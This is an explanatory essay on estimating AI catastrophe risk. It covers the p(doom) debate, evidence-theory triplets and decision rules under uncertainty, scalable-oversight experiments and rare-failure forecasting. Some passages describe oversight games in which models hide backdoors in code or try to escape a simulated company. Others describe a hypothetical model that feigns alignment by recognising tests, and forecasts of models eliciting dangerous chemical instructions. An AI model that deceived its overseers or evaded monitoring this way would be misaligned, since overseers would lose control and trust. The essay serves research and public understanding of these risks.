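Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions isn't enough to justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimate of a rare event's probability. One forecaster always reports an event's true probability. Another also knows the true probability but never reports less than 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second.

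That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because most of the noise comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event also had a true probability below 1%. But nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts of disasters comparable to losing control of AI, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. They point out that AI experts are self-selected, that a high p(doom) signals commitment in some safety circles, and that the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about extinction. These are fair points about who gives estimates.

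Their argument about incentives is weaker. They say an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. But they note in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range. The mean is also the right figure for a decision, as in the earlier example of a government that might face a 1% or a 50% risk. They leave out possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, but a principle about who has to justify a policy is not evidence that the risk is low.

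Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed little since 2024. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view that it is something like a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, summarises that work's policy advice as reducing uncertainty, relying on resilience against catastrophes, and avoiding drastic interventions that assume AI will be hard to control. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* still listed the 2024 essay among their foundational work in September 2026, beside a May 2026 essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention. Narayanan nevertheless said in a 2026 interview with Persuasion that policymakers should take AI seriously.

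### What the replies establish

A common reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. The safeguard described earlier removes the risk entirely and costs 15% of the damage from a catastrophe. A government that turns it down to save money is acting as though the risk is below 15%, so it isn't neutral just because it hasn't stated a probability. But its decision doesn't show whether the risk is actually above or below 15%, and it may have had another reason for turning the safeguard down, such as being unable to justify the cost to those who would pay it.

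In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcaster Liron Shapira accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. On the Bayesian view, a person can always give a subjective probability, even for an event that has never happened, and revise it as evidence arrives. This criticism mostly doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events but doubt that probabilities based on so little evidence are good enough to justify a law.

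Defenders of forecasting also say that explicit numbers expose disagreement. Carlsmith and his reviewers gave probabilities for each step, which showed where they disagreed most. Words like "serious" and "plausible" would have hidden that. However, a single headline number also hides disagreement. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But they praise the persuasion tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

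The strongest reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't make the risk zero. The September 2026 Indian Express opinion column *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* accepts that no empirical method can produce the probability, but points out that people can reject the prediction without rejecting precautions. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but still says dismissing the fears would be unwise.

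The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) is less careful. It quotes Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions. But the column's title is also a forecast, and it is more confident than the cited evidence supports. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", though they thought anyone trying to cause extinction would face significant constraints.

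Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the same criticism. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also do some good if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that the numbers lack support, but that doesn't favour leaving AI development alone over restricting it.

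### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep asking experts for numbers, but for more than one each. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, borrows from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that keeps chance and ignorance separate. It uses three quantities:

- belief, the strength of the evidence that an event will happen;
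- plausibility, which is what remains of 100% after subtracting the strength of the evidence that it won't;
- ignorance, the gap between the two.

In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is your ignorance, which comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If someone insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

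Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to one. Belief is C and plausibility is 1 − N. He calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, that is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. Two experts can both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% even if one reports far more ignorance than the other.

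| | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| First expert | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Suppose one expert thinks she knows everything relevant and that the outcome depends on chance, like a draw from an urn whose contents she has counted. Another expert has almost no evidence, and the little he has favors "no catastrophe" by three to one. A government advised by the second expert has good reason to pay for research, since a small discovery could change his estimate greatly. Research would not change the first expert's estimate, so a government that trusts her should spend on safeguards instead.

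The same approach offers another way to interpret the gap between sceptics and concerned experts, whose medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's paired project began at 0.1% and 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, because the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't claim they actually thought this. The concerned experts were swayed by cases of more intelligent species driving others extinct, while the sceptics expected large changes to come slowly. The groups therefore probably differed on both kinds of evidence, but nobody asked them the extra question that would have settled it.

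The formula for turning a triplet into a probability is the weakest part of the scheme because it assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones. Someone who gives each unseen side an even chance of having a star would get 5/12, or about 42%, instead of 1/3. Dividing the second expert's ignorance evenly in the same way raises his probability from 25% to 49.9%. For an expert with slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], Lohn's formula gives an absurd probability of 100%. The formula's output therefore shouldn't guide a decision when ignorance is high, which is when people would most want to use the method.

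### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining testimony, which Lohn introduces with a courtroom example. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the jury has an 80% belief that he is guilty. The other 20% isn't evidence of his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the jury has learned nothing from her.

In his appendix, he then considers two experts who estimate the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. In one version, neither admits any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying each nonzero part of one triplet by each nonzero part of the other gives four products.

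| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Yager's rule treats it as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining products by 0.71 so they add up to one again. Belief and plausibility are then both 4.2%.

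Estimates of 15% and 20% combine to 4.2% because both experts consider catastrophe unlikely, and the rules add up their judgments as independent evidence against it. If the remaining 85% and 80% instead stand for ignorance, the estimates don't conflict, and both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. The same two estimates can therefore produce a belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder.

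Lohn notes that the independence assumption fails if both experts have read the same articles, as most people who estimate AI risk have. For such cases he suggests logarithmic pooling, which for two experts without ignorance is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds. Here it gives about 17%, which is between the two original answers.

He acknowledges that no combination rule suits every case and that some give paradoxical results. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A second doctor is 99% sure the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. Under Dempster's rule, the tumour becomes certain because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

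Experts would have to guess at belief and plausibility, as they do at probability, and with less practice. The objection that Narayanan and Kapoor raise against p(doom) applies equally to a triplet, since nobody can check whether an expert's evidence justified 0.003. Lohn answers that he mainly wants to improve how people think and talk about risk, and that accuracy is secondary. On that basis, his practical advice is good and takes almost no effort to follow. He suggests that policymakers who ask an expert for a probability also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is, and how strong the evidence against it is.

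### Choosing with a range

A government can often choose sensibly without settling on one probability, although a triplet doesn't determine what it should do. Suppose it thinks the chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and has no good reason to prefer any figure in that range. It can do nothing, spend $30 billion on monitoring that halves the chance, or impose strict limits on development that cost $100 billion and cut the chance by nine-tenths.

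The expected cost of each option is the government's spending plus $1 trillion times the remaining chance of disaster. At a 20% risk, monitoring costs $30 billion and leaves a 10% chance of disaster, so its expected cost is $130 billion. An option's regret is how much its expected cost exceeds that of the cheapest option at the same probability. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

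| Option ($ billion) | Cost at 1% | Cost at 20% | Regret at 1% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 200 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Monitoring | 35 | 130 | 25 | 10 | **25** |
| Strict limits | 101 | 120 | 91 | 0 | 91 |

Monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the cheapest option at either end of the range. The government needs to check only the two ends because each option's cost is linear in the probability, so its regret is always largest at one end. If the government took the more cautious approach of minimising the largest cost instead of the largest regret, it would choose strict limits, because only the 20% case would matter. It would also choose monitoring if it used the midpoint of 10.5%, but it would then have to defend 10.5% as its estimate.

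Even a government that wants a single probability doesn't need a precise one. The policy with the lowest expected loss is doing nothing if the probability is below 6%, monitoring if it is between 6% and 17.5%, and strict limits if it is higher. Two experts who estimate 8% and 15% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates favor monitoring.

The rule still depends on the ends of the range. If the top were 50% instead of 20%, the largest regret for monitoring would be $130 billion, and the rule would lead to strict limits. Somebody has to choose those ends, with no more evidence for them than for a single probability.

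The size of the loss matters just as much. If the disaster cost more than $17.5 trillion, strict limits would be cheapest at every probability from 1% to 20%. Minimax regret does not prevent a large enough loss from deciding the policy in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this kind of reasoning and compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the stakes are infinite.

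Their own test is that a policy should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Monitoring would fail that test unless it also prevented at least $30 billion of ordinary losses, such as thefts and outages. A policy that passes is easy to defend because nobody needs to believe in the catastrophe to support it. But a government that considers only such policies may have too little protection if the risk turns out to be 20%.

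The example also assumes that the government knows how well each policy works. Another reader objected in a comment under the essay that p(doom) doesn't provide this information, which is what policymakers really need. For asteroids, scientists can calculate the risk if people do nothing, and then how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such starting point, because companies make their products more controllable in the ordinary course of business. A government can still compare three specified policies without imagining a world that has no safeguards, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk. But if strict limits raised the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they would be the most expensive option at every probability in the range.

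## Experiments on weaker overseers and stronger systems

To compare policies, we need to know how well each safeguard works, and researchers can already test one of them, supervision, on existing systems. Developers steer chatbots largely by asking people to rate answers and training the model to produce the kind they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. But if a model writes a million lines of intricate code, no rater can reliably tell whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe to run. In scalable oversight, weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise systems more capable than themselves. Experiments test whether such supervision still works and how quickly it gets worse as the gap in ability grows.

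Since nobody can test this on a superintelligence, experimenters use stand-ins. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chatbot to consult on difficult tasks. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without help. Many later experiments replace the people with a second, smaller AI model, which is quicker and lets researchers choose the size of the gap in ability.

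### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

OpenAI's Superalignment team published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), in December 2023. The experiment had three steps.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels.
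3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, which is the student's improvement over its supervisor divided by the largest improvement possible. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the perfectly supervised model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, or half the gap.

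A student might recover nothing, because its training rewards it for agreeing with the supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model already knows much of what it needs from its earlier training on text, so that even flawed labels could show it which task to do. They tested this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

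| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80%, after rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Better results, especially for large students, after adding intermediate models |
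| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points more, after extra training on the conversations without the ratings |

Encouragingly, the students nearly always beat their supervisors. But they scored worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to real alignment work because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. No single change helped on all three tasks, and Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in practice.

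On the preference task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the training data once, because they had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, supports this explanation. It derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and it warns against training for too long on weak labels.

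Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why a small model is an imperfect substitute for a human supervisor, and both suggest that their results are too optimistic. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may easily copy human mistakes. The student models had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Second, the students' training text probably included people answering similar questions, whereas a superhuman system's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text. The team ran a small test of this second concern with image models pretrained without labelled pictures, and the students still did much better than their supervisor.

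The performance gap recovered also doesn't measure the probability of keeping control. In the example above, a student that recovers 80% of the gap is right 84% of the time, but the score doesn't measure how serious its remaining errors are. The experiment also gave the student no reason to mislead its supervisor.

### A much higher score

A follow-up came from Anthropic in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, look for better ways to train a four-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter supervisor. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a preference task. The agents recovered 97% after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

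According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding, and the runner-up made coding worse, so the 97% result doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods in the production training of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% on the small models. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the best method would work at that scale.

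The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to a scoring system that held the correct answers, and keep whatever scored best. Human supervisors of a superintelligence would lack this help. The result is therefore good evidence that effective methods exist for this pair of models, but weaker evidence that anyone could recognise such a method without an answer key.

### Oversight as a contest

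In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark study systems that work against their overseers, rather than students that learn from flawed labels. They treat oversight as a game that one side wins, and they wanted a failure rate that could be compared with those in other industries. In a forum post about the study, they point out that American nuclear reactors have to keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

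The experiments measure skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A side rated d points below its opponent has a 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) chance of winning.

| Rating gap | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% |
| 800 | 1.0% |

Each AI model in the study has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model also has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as the overseer's opponent. The team estimated the game ratings by having the models play each other many times.

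Engels and colleagues expected a graph of game skill against general ability to be flat while models are too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line as they improve, and flatten again once they can't play any better. They first tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11 and 16. Once a model has worked this out, more general ability can't improve its play. The results showed all three parts of the curve.

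They then fitted curves for four games that resemble oversight more closely.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly against them | Overseers |
| Debate | A judge hears two models argue opposite answers and picks the right one | Overseers; the debaters hardly improve |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether another model has hidden a flaw in a program | Opponents |
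| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company, where a third model decides who won | Overseers |

The coding result is worrying because the models' skill as opponents rose faster than their skill as overseers, although they were still better overseers. If both trends continued, the opponents would eventually overtake the overseers. The opponents improved because more capable models produced more flaws that worked. Those working flaws were no more likely to escape detection than the ones from less capable models.

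Overseers gained more from general ability in the other three games, but when an opponent keeps getting smarter, this helps only if someone can replace the overseer with a more capable one that is also trustworthy.

### Chains of overseers

One way to get trusted overseers for stronger models is to build a chain. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if this works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Burns and colleagues tried a similar approach in training, and using intermediate models improved their results on chess. It helped only slightly on language questions in early tests and not at all on predicting human preferences.

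Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates of chains instead of running them. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step. In the table, the final system is assumed to be 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of game skill on both sides. The table compares a balanced game with one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent.

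| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success in a balanced game | Success with the overseer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one is another chance to fail. In the balanced game, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier steps, so a single step is best, even though it almost never works. When the overseer has the advantage, four steps are best. A chain of steps is therefore worth building only for tasks on which an overseer would beat an opponent of equal ability, and developers can look for such tasks now.

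The multiplication treats each step's result as independent of the others. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, so errors could build up or fade. For example, if the first overseer wrongly approves a model, everything that model later approves is in doubt.

### The success rates at 400 points

When the final system is 400 points above the first overseer and each game uses its best number of steps, the predicted success rates for oversight are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The last two are barely above the 9.1% chance that a player 400 points behind has of winning an ordinary contest. This comparison is rough, because 400 points of general ability may not mean 400 points of skill in a game.

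Debate's predicted success rate of 51.7% is only 1.7 points better than a judge would get by tossing a coin, whereas players who act at random in the other games almost never win. Debate's higher rate is therefore not good evidence that it keeps working across a gap of this size.

Engels and colleagues got these rates for a 400-point gap by extending the fitted lines, assuming that neither side's skill levels off. The 14 models they tested had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap was 274 points. In their forum post, they put success near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, though this can't apply to Debate, where they expect it to settle near 50%. They ran the tests in early 2025, and much more capable models now exist, so somebody could check whether the lines continue.

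### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues propose that researchers could use better versions of these experiments to estimate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because he and his colleagues had estimated that the chance of the explosion igniting the atmosphere was less than three in 100,000.

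The constant, p, is the probability of losing control in one attempt to oversee one system. If developers make such attempts at regular intervals, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engels and colleagues use this formula to derive a control half-life, the time until that chance falls to 50%. With one attempt a year and a 10% risk each time, the half-life is about 6.6 years. Making attempts half as often doubles it to about 13 years, and cutting the risk of each annual attempt to 1% raises it to about 69 years. The half-life is useful because it shows that governments could reduce the danger by making risky attempts rarer as well as safer.

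The formula assumes a constant hazard rate: the chance of catastrophe in each period, given that none has happened yet, stays the same. But as in the earlier example of ten AI systems, the 10% might instead be the chance that the method doesn't work at all. In that case, the chance of keeping control through seven attempts would be 90%, not 48%.

Tegmark's own public figure is much higher than 10%. PC Gamer reports that he did calculations of this kind and found it 90% likely that a highly advanced AI could pose a threat to humanity. It also reports that he wants AI companies to calculate the constant too. "Could pose a threat" is vaguer than "will escape control", so it isn't clear from this wording which event the 90% describes.

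The number probably comes from the games, since the predicted failure rates are 86.5% for Mafia, 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames. But Engels and colleagues don't present any of these rates as the Compton constant. They describe their games as relatively simple and say that win rates measured in more realistic settings would provide an estimate of the constant.

### From a lost game to lost control

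Reading 90% as the probability of losing control requires several further assumptions, and the choice of gap affects the number most. In an ordinary contest, the weaker side fails 64% of the time at a gap of 100 points, 91% at 400 and 99% at 800. The 90% figure depends on choosing 400, but nobody knows which gap is relevant, because neither a superintelligence nor a team of human overseers with good tools has a Chatbot Arena rating. People's votes on chatbot answers may also be a poor measure of the abilities that matter for control.

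The games also assume that the system is hostile, since the opponents were instructed to work against their overseers. Whether advanced systems will do this without being told to is one of the main things experts disagree about, and the games provide no evidence on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a superintelligence works against its overseers, and that the overseers fail 90% of the time if it does. The probability of losing control this way is then 18%. Someone who thinks hostility is nearly certain can keep an estimate close to 90%, but that estimate depends mostly on their belief about hostility and not on the experiments.

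The games also probably don't resemble real oversight closely enough. A judge loses at Debate by picking the wrong answer to something like a reading or logic question. In Wargames, the escape is fictional, and another language model decides whether it succeeded. A real developer can restrict a system's access, inspect its records and switch it off, but the games include few of these options. On the other hand, a model instructed to deceive may be a poor imitation of one that became deceptive through training. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models for the role, but many of those they used were proprietary, so they couldn't retrain them. These differences could make real oversight easier or harder than the games, so they don't favor a lower estimate over a higher one.

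The last assumption is that one game can represent control as a whole. Suppose an overseer catches a hostile system's harmful actions 10% of the time. If the system needs only one such action to escape for good, she loses control 90% of the time. But if it needs to succeed at 22 separate actions, and she can shut it down after catching any one of them, the same overseer keeps control about 90% of the time. As with the barriers in the bowtie, the second figure holds only if her misses are independent.

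## Measuring how often models misbehave

In the oversight games, researchers told one model to work against another. A developer about to release a model also needs to know how often it will misbehave when nobody has told it to. The obvious method is to run the model many times and count the failures. If 50 runs out of 10,000 go wrong, the rate is probably close to 0.5%. But testers often see no failures, and that doesn't mean the rate is zero.

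### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that it never misbehaves in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

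After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 runs aren't enough to establish that. 95% confidence means that if the true rate were any higher than the bound, at least 95% of tests this size would find a failure. This doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test.

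Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, and even that bound may be too high. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic study (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), notes that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one failure in a million, a billion queries would produce a thousand failures.

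The bound is also too low if the runs aren't independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, repeating a scenario adds little information, and she has closer to 100 trials than 10,000. Her upper bound is then about 3%, not 0.03%.

A more serious problem is that p depends on the inputs as well as the model. Suppose the model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain trick, which appears in one test input out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. If someone then publishes the trick and one user in 200 tries it, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, or 5,000 failures in a million uses instead of 300. The calculation is correct only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs.

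### Working from a model's internals

Developers commonly deal with rare failures by searching for inputs that cause them and training the model not to fail on those inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that this can't help when the bad inputs are too rare to find. It proposes using the network's structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output, without having to find an input that causes one.

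A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Testers normally feed in one input at a time. In the proposed method, researchers instead start with a statistical description of all the inputs, such as the average of each number and how the numbers vary together. They calculate how each layer changes this description, then work out how often the output would set off a catastrophe detector, a program that flags disastrous actions.

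For example, suppose the detector goes off only if 20 internal signals are unusually strong at once. If each is that strong in 1 case out of 100, and they are independent, the probability that the detector goes off is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No practical amount of sampling could measure a number that small. But the signals could share a cause, as the barriers in the bowtie could, and then the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

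The Alignment Research Center hopes such an estimate could also expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Such a model might recognise tests so reliably that no tester ever catches it, but very rarely it would presumably mistake a test for real use. Its probability of a catastrophic action during testing would then be tiny, yet still much higher than that of a harmless model, which would take such an action only by accident. Even a rough estimate could therefore distinguish the two. But the estimate would require a good catastrophe detector, which the center acknowledges it doesn't yet know how to build.

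### How well the tail estimates work

To test estimates of rare events, researchers need events whose true probability they can find out. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a harmless event in which a small language model chooses a particular word or word fragment as its next output. They ran models with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get the true rates, and selected outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

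One kind of method, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common in testing and then corrects for the increase. If a trigger phrase appears in one input out of a million, a tester can put it into half of the test inputs, which makes it 500,000 times as common. If the model fails whenever the phrase appears, and only then, half of the test runs fail, and dividing that rate by 500,000 gives the true rate of one in a million. The other kind splits the model's internal state from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so that about 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

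Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the internal methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, so it fails in the same cases as the usual search for bad inputs.

Some of the estimates were zero, which their error measure couldn't handle, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester wouldn't have the true probabilities, because she is trying to find them. They propose an error measure that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

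Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, which is easy to measure. At every stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the event and generates new ones near them. When they penalised errors in both directions about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer that bias, so the choice of method depends on how much worse they judge underestimates to be than overestimates.

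The Alignment Research Center has moved to simpler networks, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random connection strengths. They tracked the statistical description layer by layer, including how far it departs from a bell curve, and compared the result with an estimate from 5,695 samples, which took a similar amount of computation. Sampling at that scale gives almost no information about probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 1 in 570,000.

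That is a large improvement, but a random network hasn't learned anything, and the method's guarantees don't extend to trained ones. The team suspects that analyzing a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, provided the analyst also knows how the network was trained. If this conjecture, which they call bold, is true, someone could, for example, predict how often one chess program beats another without letting them play. For now, nobody can use these methods to estimate the chance that a commercial model does something catastrophic.

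### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues developed a method that already works on commercial models. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. But a tester who sends the same query many times may find that it produces the bad behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, even though a single attempt would almost certainly have looked safe. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A thousand queries can all get safe answers and still have very different elicitation probabilities.

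They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in queries.

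| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten worst queries in the test set and extended it. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, gives some reason to expect the worst queries to fall along a line.

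Researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

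Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would write one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, the team sampled full answers and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

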